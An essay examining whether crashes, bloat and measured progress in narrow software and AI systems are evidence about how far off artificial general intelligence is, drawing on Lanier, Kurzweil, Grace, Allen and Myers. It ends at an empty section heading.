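# Whether progress in narrow software systems shows how far away artificial general intelligence is

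## The inference from narrow systems to AGI and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do, including work its makers did not build it for. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

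Researchers don't agree on a definition of AGI. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions and guessed that 100 experts would give 100 related but different ones. By their estimate, many definitions require a system to be at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, while OpenAI's definition (a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) is closer to the 99th percentile. Two people can therefore agree about the current state of AI and still give different dates for AGI because they define it differently.

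People often base a forecast of when AGI will arrive, or *timeline*, on software they already know. Some of this is ordinary software, such as an operating system, which people write by hand for a fixed purpose and don't present as intelligent. Some is narrow AI, which performs one task or a small family of tasks, such as chess or translation. Morris and colleagues' table of systems lists calculator software and compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) under "Narrow Non-AI", and counts the chess computer Deep Blue and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as narrow AI. Here, "narrow system" means either kind. A crash in an operating system is evidence about hand-written code and the companies that sell it, and a chess program's rating is evidence about a method for playing chess, but neither is obviously evidence about AGI.

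It is unclear where narrow AI ends. Under the test in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a system is narrow if people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure it after a small change in context or goal before it works as well again. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) rejects the textbook "single task or domain" definition for current models, since a model that "only does language" does an enormous number of things. It measures narrowness by how many human interventions a system needs, so one that needs a hundred per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also object to a two-way split between narrow and general and propose five levels, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports. For the inference to AGI, the range of tasks in the evidence matters more than whether the system is labeled narrow. Someone who cites a broad language model's programming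 scores as a sign that AGI is near is still reasoning from a narrow set of tasks to a wide one.

### The two directions

The pessimistic form of the inference is that AGI must be far off because narrow systems improve slowly or stay unreliable. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has made similar complaints about everyday software. Wood (2010), in *AI, buggy software, and the Singularity*, responds to people with long experience in software who doubt that anyone can write a program as complex as a human-level AI and have it work. The economist Robin Hanson arrived at long timelines by asking AI researchers how far their own fields had come. More recently, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* listed among its reasons the "dismal" progress in self-driving cars and the fact that AI could not yet replace human translators.

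The optimistic form of the inference is that AGI must be near because narrow systems are improving fast. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that "if you just eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", you come to think AGI will arrive by 2026 or 2027, though he thought a mild delay more likely. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons, meaning the length of task that AI models can complete on their own, make the same inference from measured trends.

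### Distance over rate

Both forms come down to the sum a driver does on a motorway:

$$\text{years left} = \frac{\text{remaining distance}}{\text{rate of progress}}$$

Pessimists and optimists tend to argue about how fast AI is progressing. *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, points out that the time left until AGI depends just as much on how far there is to go, and compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is fast but has a long way to travel.

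*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI models on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57, a gain of roughly 15 points a year. If that rate continued, the remaining 43 points would take just under three years, and AGI would arrive in 2028. Many people make this kind of estimate in their heads, usually with worse data. Hendrycks and colleagues do not make the calculation themselves, and they warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

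For the answer to mean anything, four things have to hold:

1. The narrow system, or the set of tasks, is a fair sample of what AGI requires.
2. The scale that records the progress can also measure the remaining distance.
3. The rate will hold.
4. The builders of AGI will use the same methods.

The inference assumes that the tasks used to test AI are a fair sample of what general intelligence requires. *AI is Racing Forward* argues that people test AI on tasks that are easy to grade, such as passing the bar exam rather than practising law. Those tasks have clear right and wrong answers, which also makes them the easiest to train an AI on. The essay imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, then gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems likely to win every event until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate. A reader commented that several of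 the essay's examples of what AI could not do, such as reminiscing with an old friend, show a lack of information more than a lack of intelligence. That seems right for those examples, and two years have passed since, but the general concern about which tasks are chosen for tests remains.

The pessimist's sample is biased in the opposite direction. Wood notes that desktop software is buggy partly because customers tolerate bugs, and makers release it knowing this. Where a failure would be a disaster, programmers achieve much higher reliability at much higher cost. Crashes on home computers are therefore a poor guide to how reliable programmers can make software. Wood adds that defects don't rule out intelligence, since the human brain has many.

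**Measurable distance.** GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero in the Hendrycks table on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Applied to that row alone, the formula has a remaining distance of ten points and a rate of zero, so AGI never arrives. If the rows are added up first, the formula gives three years. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this problem by recalculating AI scores under a range of averaging rules, from ones that let strong abilities make up for weak ones to ones that penalize any gap. Under the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, a single zero makes the whole result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 are equally far along.

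Nobody has a principled way to divide up human abilities or decide how much each one matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, raised this problem in 2013 in *When Will AI Be Created?* Thirteen years later, Burnell and colleagues still find it unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from matching human cognition, and they report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* doesn't use a scale. It lists six problems, including continual learning and reliability, and treats the distance to AGI as the time each one takes to solve, so there may be no meaningful halfway point.

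The inference assumes that software progresses at a steady rate, but MIRI says progress comes in fits and starts, and gives an example from mathematics. In the early 1920s, David Hilbert told an audience that all of them would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would live to see a certain result about a power of the square root of two. The actual order was the reverse. The result about the power came a few years later, Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unsettled when MIRI wrote in 2013.

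A lack of past breakthroughs is no safer to extrapolate than rapid progress. Wood criticizes the argument that sixty years without a fundamental breakthrough in AI rule one out in the next ten, and compares it to the astronomer Simon Newcomb's argument in October 1903 that powered flight was hopeless, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. Extrapolation does have some support, since MIRI cites Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which pundits found it hard to beat simple trend lines. But MIRI asks for a measure that progresses regularly enough to extrapolate and on which a given level robustly implies AGI. Computer chess met the first condition for decades but never came close to meeting the second. MIRI knew of no measure that met both.

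The inference assumes that narrow systems and AGI depend on the same methods. Martin Budden, commenting on Wood's post, said that a better chess or navigation algorithm is no advance in AI, because it generally cannot be used outside its own field. He compared such work to early progress on the internal combustion engine, which was no advance in aeronautics, though aeroplanes later needed engines. Wood thinks of the mind as a set of modules, so he sees better translation or speech recognition as preparation for AGI. But he also allows that a theoretical breakthrough on one hard part, such as forming new concepts, might suddenly put all the other modules to use. If so, narrow progress could accumulate for years without bringing AGI visibly closer and then contribute all at once, rather than at a constant rate.

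### How far one observation should move a forecast

Evidence can fail to settle a question and still be worth something, and probability theory gives a way to say how much. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. The University of Dundee's *Updating odds* gives the rule for using it:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

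Prior odds are the odds before the observation and posterior odds are the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a large ratio raises them a lot, though not always enough to make the hypothesis likely. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects about 1 person in 15,000, in which 70% of people with the syndrome have a certain eye feature, compared with 7% of everyone else. The ratio is 10, which is strong evidence, but someone with the feature still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the syndrome.

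An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the fact that operating systems still crash should change someone's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Suppose AGI is either 20 or 200 years away, and the probability of seeing crashes today is 95% if it is 20 years away and 99% if it is 200. The first probability is high because building AGI doesn't require fixing desktop computers first. The likelihood ratio in favour of 200 years is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who started at even odds should now be 51% confident in the later date, and someone who started at 25% should move to just under 26%.

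More crashes add little evidence. It would take seventeen independent observations of this strength to double the odds, and crashes aren't independent, because they mostly reflect the same fact that companies ship software with bugs.

The most disputable number is the 95% probability of seeing crashes if AGI is 20 years off. Someone might believe that AGI will be an enormous hand-written program, and that programmers must therefore learn to write enormous programs reliably before anyone can build it. On that view, crashes would be surprising if AGI were only 20 years off. If the 95% is lowered to 30%, the ratio rises to 3.3, which raises a 50% probability that AGI is further off to 77%. The argument's force therefore comes almost entirely from a belief about how people will build AGI rather than from the crashes.

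Likewise, an AI passing a hard exam is good evidence that AGI is near only if that result would be likely with AGI near and unlikely with AGI far away. A real forecast spreads its probability over many dates, and many observations fit nearly all of them. One contributor to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* says they have already seen everything that ought to come before AGI, and would not be shocked to hear in 2, 10 or 20 years that a project was on the brink of it.

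### Why a bad argument for "far" is no argument for "near"

If the crash argument is worthless, the person at 51% goes back to 50%, not down to 10%. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a page on a principle that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about in 2007, explains that one can't reach the truth simply by negating the conclusions of faulty reasoning. *AI is Racing Forward* arguably makes the opposite mistake. It shows that nobody can see all the work left before AGI and concedes that this doesn't prove how far away AGI is, but still concludes that AGI is not near. One commenter agreed that forecasting is difficult but did not accept the conclusion.

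Objections to one side's inference also tend to apply to the other's. Anyone who dismisses operating systems as a poor sample of what AGI requires needs to explain why programming tests are a better one. Similarly, anyone who tells pessimists that breakthroughs can come unexpectedly has to admit that fast progress can stall.

The two directions are not equally weak in every respect. AI companies are trying to reach AGI by extending language models, and nobody is trying to reach it by extending an operating system, so progress in language models is much more likely to involve the right methods. The inference from that progress may still fail on the other assumptions. Failures can also provide limited evidence. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one of their ten faculties to be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. GPT-5's zero for memory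 storage is thus good evidence that GPT-5 was not AGI, but very little evidence of how long the gap would last.

In 2013, MIRI's position was that nobody could reasonably be 70% confident that AGI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. A forecaster in 2026 has much more evidence and may well be justified in being more confident than that. But confidence in a near date requires evidence that would be surprising if AGI were far off, and the failure of the crash argument is not evidence of that kind.

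## Crashes, bloat and slow improvement in everyday software

The argument that crashes show AGI is far off assumes that people will write AGI by hand, much as they write an operating system. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued for something close to this assumption in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay for the website Edge. He was attacking several ideas popular among technologists, including that software would get better as hardware got faster and that computers would overtake people in about 2020. Lanier wrote that before computers could design their own successors, someone would have to write the software that starts the process, and that nobody had shown any sign of being able to.

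Lanier also considered whether software could evolve through random variation and selection, so that nobody would need to write it. Researchers had worked on this for over a decade by then. Lanier, who took part in such research, found some results impressive but thought none would make software in general any better.

### Lanier's reverse Moore's Law

Lanier describes Moore's Law as the trend for computation to get twice as fast for a given cost roughly every year and a half. In software he saw "a reverse Moore's Law": as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, programs become slower and more bloated until they use up the gain. He admitted that this wasn't entirely fair, because speech recognition and translation had improved and engineers were learning to run larger databases and networks. But the core techniques of software had not kept up with hardware. Lanier had hated the operating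 system Unix in the 1970s, and in 2000 the industry's great hope was Linux, which he regarded as Unix under a new name.

His main example is a program that indexed the files on his laptop so he could search them by content. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. By 2000 his laptop was far better in every respect, but he had to leave the program running overnight.

Part of the explanation is that, for many problems, doubling the size of the problem more than doubles the time a computer needs to solve it. If the time grows with the square of the size, twice as much data takes four times as long. At Lanier's rate, hardware speed doubles every year and a half, so hardware needs three years to make up the difference. In the worst cases each additional item doubles the time, so a year and a half of hardware progress lets a computer handle only one more item in the same time. Lanier saw no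 evidence that hardware would improve fast enough under Moore's Law to outpace this growth without new and unforeseen ideas.

The indexing program had a different problem. Lanier says hard disks had grown faster than the connections computers use to read them. Suppose, for illustration, that a new disk holds 100 times as many files and the computer can read them ten times as fast. If indexing the old disk took one hour, indexing the new one takes ten, even though the program indexes ten times as many files an hour. The user waits longer because there are more files to index, and the program itself may be no worse than before.

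Lanier's other causes have more to do with how people build large programs. He stresses *brittleness* most, meaning that software "breaks before it bends", so one small fault can stop the whole program. Large programs also accumulate old code, and programmers spend more and more effort on subtle incompatibilities between pieces that other people wrote for other purposes. Planning ahead would help the next programmer, but it is slow and expensive, and the pressure to release new versions for faster processors discourages it.

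Lanier also argued more generally that, in every known case, a layer of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much. In a computer, the operating system is a slow-changing layer, and the applications that run on it are a fast-changing one. Germs soon become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls, and a programmer can write a new web applet quickly, but it will look much like all the others. He was responding to colleagues who hoped that a single fast layer would be enough. They imagined a neural network (a program that learns from examples) running on Linux and growing until it could rewrite its own operating system.

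Lanier asks whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of something intrinsic to software. He says no question matters more to the future of mankind if the forecasts of superintelligent machines have any credibility, but he doesn't answer it. He finds "at least some metaphorical support" for the intrinsic view in the slowness of natural evolution, and he suspects that some of the bad habits he describes would persist even if non-human agents wrote the code. He expects no superintelligent engineers from computers, provided that the past fifty years of software are a fair guide to the next fifty. Most of his argument is about why software was bad in 2000, and very little of it is about whether the past is a fair guide.

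### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the forecasters Lanier had criticized, replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He attributed Lanier's view to "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's term for the way people immersed in today's difficulties underestimate how far their field as a whole will advance. His example is the human genome. In 1985, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it. When they heard of a plan to finish in 15 years, they thought it would take hundreds of years.

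The arithmetic supports Kurzweil here. At a constant rate, transcribing the genome would have taken 10,000 years. If the amount transcribed had doubled every year, it would have taken less than 14. But the biochemists knew how long the genome was, and each stretch counted about equally toward the total. Nobody has a comparable figure for the software of an AGI, so a forecaster can't say that it is one ten-thousandth finished. Kurzweil's other example, the growth of the Internet from tens of thousands of nodes to tens of millions in a decade, also has a simple unit to count.

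Both examples are also successes that Kurzweil picked in hindsight. Lanier had already asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether Kurzweil chose points to fit the curves he wanted. Lanier noted that a pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s to "prove" that space exploration was winding down. Kurzweil replied that his curves became clearer as he added more points. He also said that each technology does level off, and that the pressure to replace it then grows, as when transistors took over from vacuum tubes. His evidence for this came from hardware, but Lanier's complaint was that progress in hardware doesn't carry over to software.

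Kurzweil says that complex programs can be very reliable, and points to the ones that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care. He knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused. These examples refute the idea that complex software must be fragile, but Lanier's claim was a little narrower. He said that it was essentially impossible to make complex software that was both reliable and easy to modify, and that engineers could only approximate this at great expense. Landing software is expensive, and its makers don't have to add new features every few months.

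Kurzweil invited anyone who missed the responsive computers of the past to try doing real work on one. He said interfaces lag because users keep asking for more functions, and that if users stopped asking, faster hardware would soon remove the delays. That seems a better explanation of bloat than a law of software decay, and it fits the indexing program well.

He also compared speech recognition programs by price and ability. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and couldn't follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from better software and how much from faster computers.

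Kurzweil estimated that productivity in programming as a whole doubled about every six years. His teams of three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen or more had done in a year or more 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, the work took about a fourteenth of the labor, which works out to one doubling every six or seven years. But this is one developer's recollection of his own projects, and it measures how fast people write programs rather than how good the programs are.

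With this estimate, Kurzweil also concedes a good deal to Lanier. He estimated that the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. Over thirty years, doubling every six years multiplies software productivity by 32, while doubling every year multiplies price-performance by about a billion. Both men therefore thought that software was falling far behind hardware, but they disagreed about whether this mattered. Kurzweil thought it didn't, for two reasons.

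Kurzweil argued that engineers could copy the methods of the brain. This was also his answer to Lanier's point about runaway computing costs: the brain thinks in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so its methods cannot require impossible amounts of computation. He also argued that the software of intelligence need not be a huge set of hand-written rules. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers used "self-organizing" methods such as neural networks, which often behaved in complex ways that their designers had not predicted. Kurzweil did not consider these methods an easy short cut, but he thought they could make a system more complex without making it more brittle. If he was right about that, the troubles of hand-written software, however bad, are a poor guide to the difficulty of AGI.

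### Measured progress in algorithms

Lanier's premise that software improves slowly can be partly checked against records, which people have kept for some kinds of program. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace's report for MIRI, collects many of them. Grace wanted to know how quickly AI might improve after someone builds AGI, not how far away AGI is, but her figures are still relevant to Lanier's premise.

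| Task | Rate of improvement | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability: finding out whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | Gains varied widely between problems |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points (a rating of playing strength) a year over four decades | Better hardware accounts for roughly half |
| Go | About one stone (a handicap unit) a year over three decades | Better hardware accounts for roughly half |
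| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 more digits a year over two decades | Computing power grew ten-thousand-fold, and its share of the gain is unclear |
| Mixed integer programming: optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers | Speed roughly doubled every year for some algorithms | The problem attracted attention because of its fast progress |

Across the areas she studied, Grace found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, so algorithms account for between a third and a half of the total. If they account for half of the 50 Elo points that chess programs gain each year, they add 250 points in a decade. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 250-point advantage can expect to score about 81%. A chess program should therefore comfortably beat one ten years older on the same computer, which is the opposite of what a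 reverse Moore's Law would imply.

The differences between tasks are at least as striking as the average. A satisfiability solver that gets 5 to 15% faster each year becomes between 1.6 and 4 times as fast in ten years, while an algorithm that doubles in speed every year becomes about a thousand times as fast. Someone could find a respectable example to argue either that software progresses slowly or that it progresses quickly.

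Grace warns about this kind of selection, and her own data illustrate it. Satisfiability solvers improved much faster in surveys that picked test problems after the fact than in competitions. Enthusiasts tend to favor the faster examples. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed, a claim that *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* describes as bold. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) object that claims about algorithmic progress have often relied on inadequate data or narrowly focused problems. Their own study drew on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, and they list Grace's work on satisfiability and factoring among earlier studies of particular algorithms.

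The premise that software barely improves is therefore false in general, though it may still be true of the software Lanier was complaining about. Grace measured speed and accuracy on well-defined tasks, and she expects such measures to overstate the progress people care about, since qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones. She notes that developers also want their algorithms to be general and simple to maintain, but her figures don't cover either quality. They also don't cover how well a large program's parts fit together or how easily someone can change one part without breaking another, which is most of what Lanier meant by "unwieldy". The only number in the exchange that comes close to measuring those qualities is Kurzweil's estimate of his own teams' productivity.

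In 2013 Grace summarized progress in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. She reported "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" over the preceding decades, with faster progress more recently on some vision tasks. Four years later AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, added a note that machine learning was generally thought to have moved faster since. Extrapolating from her summary would have missed most of what followed. Grace had also pointed out a reason for caution, that progress that slows on one scale always accelerates on some other. When a translation program is already right more than 90% of the time, another percentage point arguably adds much more to its usefulness than a point gained at 30%.

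### Bugs and intelligence

Wood denied that persistent bugs in everyday software, which Lanier predicted, would rule out human-level AI. Wood also described research on making ordinary computers more dependable. Microsoft was developing an experimental operating system, by coincidence called Singularity, that ran every program and device driver in its own sealed compartment. Programs in different compartments could not share memory, and no program could modify its own code, so a fault in one was less likely to bring down the rest.

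A reader, Paul Beardow, said that this approach seemed to limit the effects of errors rather than eliminate them. He said engineers do something similar in aircraft and other safety-critical systems, running several redundant systems in the hope that they don't all have the same bug. This answers part of Lanier's complaint about brittleness, because engineers can arrange several fallible programs so that the whole keeps working even if a single fault breaks one of them.

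Wood's argument that a system with defects can still be intelligent depends on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do when it works, and reliability, which is how often it works. A chess computer that crashes once a day still plays just as well between crashes. Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from a race of superintelligent robots, who would linger pathetically and beg people to reboot them. But the crash in his joke happens after someone has built the robots, so it does not delay their creation.

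Beardow was more worried about a fault that leaves the system running but produces wrong answers. He asked whether people would trust an AI with such a fault or think it had "a logical mental disease". Lanier thought bad software prevents advanced AI, but Wood expected advanced AI to clean it up. He hoped that AIs would learn to review and debug their own source code, and that each repair would make harder repairs possible. His hope may be reasonable, but it can't show that AGI is near, because it assumes an AI that already programs well.

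### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a different argument for a distant date in *MIT Technology Review*. They were responding to Kurzweil's forecast that a "singularity", after which machine intelligence exceeds all human capabilities, would come in about 2045. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes their article at length. Like Lanier, they argued that running existing software faster is not enough. Smarter software, they wrote, "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and they thought science had only begun to develop that understanding.

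They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In the passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they say that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialized knowledge and have to expand their theories in increasingly complicated ways. They compare brain science to nuclear fusion and cancer research, where breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule either. In an extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they concede that the growth in complexity should one day end, since the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical principles.

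The complexity brake is a better argument than the one from crashes because it concerns knowledge that AGI might need, but it has no numbers. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the article into steps and finds that the controversial ones are all claims that progress is too slow to reach a certain point by 2045. Without comparable measures of how far brain science and AI have come and how fast they are moving, it is hard to tell whether "slow" and "a long way to go" mean a date before or after 2045.

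Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. In *Kurzweil Responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), he said he had written his 2005 book to answer earlier objections of this kind, including the complaint that hardware may grow exponentially but "software is stuck in the mud". To Allen's remark that trends in technology are not physical laws, he answered that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from events that nobody can predict one by one. Each molecule in a gas moves at random, yet the gas as a whole behaves very regularly, and he thought the same was true of technology projects and the overall trend. But a gas is regular because its molecules are so numerous and move more or less independently. Research projects in one field are far fewer, and they share ideas and sources of money, so a single wrong assumption can hold back many of them at once.

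Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design is less complicated than Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it is small. But he was no more precise than Allen and Greaves about the speed of software progress. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* identifies the rate at which people gain the understanding needed for software as a key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators. It adds that in his argument software develops "fast" in some sense, without that speed being measured in years or compared with hardware.

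Others denied that AGI requires this understanding. Cannon argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. In 2010, Wood wrote that open questions about consciousness shouldn't stop anyone from building software that takes questions in ordinary language and gives good, understandable answers. Language models now do this, although the questions about consciousness are still open.

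### Trained systems and their own failures

AI companies built the most general AI systems of 2026 by training very large neural networks on text, code and images, rather than by working from a map of the brain. Training gradually adjusts billions of numbers in the network so that its output fits the examples better. Programmers write the training procedure and choose the network's general design, but they don't write the rules by which it translates a sentence or corrects a program.

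Lanier's strongest premise was that someone would have to write the software of intelligence, but nobody had to write it for the abilities AI has so far. His argument about layers has also turned out to be weak. A large neural network running on Linux is almost exactly the case he dismissed, and its abilities changed enormously while the operating system under it changed relatively little. AI models have since written operating systems too.

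Kurzweil was right about self-organizing methods but mostly wrong that the key knowledge would come from studying the brain. In 2001 he predicted that scientists would have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and he called this a conservative scenario. He expected those models to guide the software of human-level AI, which he predicted would arrive around 2030. His best example was Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and used the models to help a speech recognizer pick out one speaker against background noise. Speech recognition later improved mainly because researchers trained neural networks on large amounts of recorded speech. These networks borrow loosely from biology, but their builders did not copy the brain region by region.

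Kurzweil never called the brain the only route, and in his 2011 reply he noted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. That remark describes the following fifteen years better than his main scenario does. It also counts against Allen and Greaves, who thought that understanding cognition was a precondition. They may still be right that the last stretch to AGI requires this understanding, but they expected the lack of it to hold up progress much earlier than it did.

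Neural networks still depend on conventional operating systems, storage and networking equipment, all of which sometimes fail. Engineers save copies of a network during training and restart from the latest copy after a failure. The crashes waste time and money, but they haven't stopped anyone from training a more capable model.

Trained systems also have a reliability problem that Lanier's account of brittleness doesn't fit. Hand-written software often fails by stopping, while a language model is more likely to continue and give a plausible wrong answer, which is close to what Beardow feared. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* warns that the company's Claude models can produce quotations that look authentic but have no basis in fact, and can write things that "might look correct but are very mistaken".

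Such failures are harder to detect than crashes. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, the usual alarms for service outages still work for machine-learning systems, but an alarm based on output quality is tricky to define, and more so as the model becomes more complex. Tests before release help only partly, because even stable tests don't always match what people experience when they use the model.

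This kind of unreliability does bear on the distance to AGI, because much human work consists of long chains of steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time, or about 90% of the time if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects one, so a model that checks its own work can do considerably better. Over tasks of this length, reliability is part of what a system is able to do, so Wood's distinction between reliability and capability is less clear.

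## How complex a general mind must be, and whether today's tools matter

Some programmers would expect AGI to be distant even if software never crashed, because they think a mind is too complex to program. Teams already struggle to write operating systems, and a mind must be more complex, so on this view no team could come close to finishing a program for one.

### The argument from size

OS/360, which IBM built for its mainframe computers in the 1960s, took perhaps 5,000 person-years to design, write and document, according to Fred Brooks, who managed the project and described it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). In 2001 David Wheeler counted about 30 million lines of source code in one release of Red Hat Linux, which includes many programs besides the operating system. He estimated that writing it all in the conventional way would have taken about 8,000 person-years.

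Wheeler's figures come to 3,750 lines per person per year. The biologist P.Z. Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), quotes Kurzweil arguing against "the notion that it would require trillions of lines of code" to match the brain. At Wheeler's rate, one trillion lines would take about 270 million person-years, or about 27,000 years for 10,000 programmers. Hiring more programmers might not help much, since by Brooks's best-known rule, adding people to a late software project makes it later.

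These numbers are a fair estimate of the work needed to build AGI only if someone has to write everything a finished mind contains. In that case, AGI would be a very long way off.

### The genome as a limit on the design

Evolution has already produced general intelligence, and the human genome contains the information needed to specify it. The genome has about 3.2 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome fits into 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, including one sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that removing the repetition leaves 23 million bytes of useful information, which is less than the size of Microsoft Word.

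By 2010 Kurzweil was using a figure of 50 million bytes, about half of it for the brain. He equated that half with a million lines of code, according to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, a reprint of the blog post in which Myers first attacked the idea. At Wheeler's rate, writing a million lines would take about 270 person-years, a small fraction of the work IBM put into OS/360.

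Source code compresses well too, so 25 million compressed bytes might correspond to several million ordinary lines. Kurzweil's allowance for repetition is also disputable. But even without any compression, the entire genome comes to 32 million lines at his 25 bytes a line, about the size of the Linux release that Wheeler counted. The genome also includes the instructions for every organ besides the brain.

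Myers objected that the genome doesn't encode the brain's design. He said it contains molecular tools and bits of conditional logic that make cells respond to their surroundings, and that the brain then develops through interactions between cells. Biologists, he said, understand only a tiny fraction of these interactions. In his second post, Myers argued that the amount of information in a seed doesn't put an upper limit on the complexity of the process it starts. Similarly, the number of transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show that operating systems and computer games must be simple. A perfect imitation of the processor also wouldn't include the game Halo: Reach, which someone would still have to write.

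Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. Press reports of a talk had suggested that Kurzweil wanted to work out the brain from the genome within ten years. He replied that he had said two decades, and that the genome was only evidence about how much information the design contains. He still held that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". The neurologist Steven Novella answered in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no brain exists before that interaction. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself, and the language areas need to hear language.

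Novella is right about how brains develop, but that doesn't make the argument from size sound. Programmers don't have to write the surroundings a child learns from. If they could write a program that grew into an adult intelligence given a few years of video and conversation, they would have built AGI, and the relevant size would be that of the program they started with. Myers's comparison with the processor has the same problem. Programmers had to write the games that run on Intel chips, but a child learns its native language without anyone writing it into its brain.

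His objection does expose a real gap in the calculation. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, so some of the design may be in the cell and in the physics and chemistry that make it work. Computer scientists have a standard way to deal with this. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a given machine. For two machines general enough to imitate each other, the two lengths obey

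$$K_{\text{computer}}(x) \le K_{\text{cell}}(x) + c$$

where *x* is the design and *c* is the length of a program that makes the computer imitate the cell. Treating the cell as a machine in this sense is an idealization, but it makes the disagreement clearer. Kurzweil estimated the first term on the right and assumed that *c* was small. Myers in effect thinks that it could be enormous. Nobody has measured it, but it only has to cover the parts of cell biology that affect how a brain thinks. Fungi have much of the same cellular machinery and no brains, which suggests that a good deal of it has nothing to do with intelligence.

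The genome's size is even weaker evidence of how long people will take to find such a program. A short program can be extremely hard to find. There are $2^{200{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs of 25 million bytes, a number with about 60 million digits, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours. Kurzweil expected brain scans to guide the search, but we can't estimate from the genome's size how quickly scanning would succeed.

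Myers's best objection is that Kurzweil gave no baseline for how much anyone knows about the brain, no measure of how much remained to be learned, and no rate of progress. Calling the growth "exponential" doesn't supply them. Myers remarks that a penny in the bank today won't be a million dollars in 20 years. It would be if it doubled every nine months, but if it doubled once a decade it would be four cents.

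Novella adds that a problem can get harder as work on it advances. He wrote in 2010 that speech recognition was seeing diminishing returns in accuracy, as if each one percent of improvement were ten times as hard as the one before. Speech recognition has since improved more than this suggested, but other problems may still follow that pattern. His broader point was that nobody yet knew how complex the brain's higher functions were.

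### Designed and learned complexity

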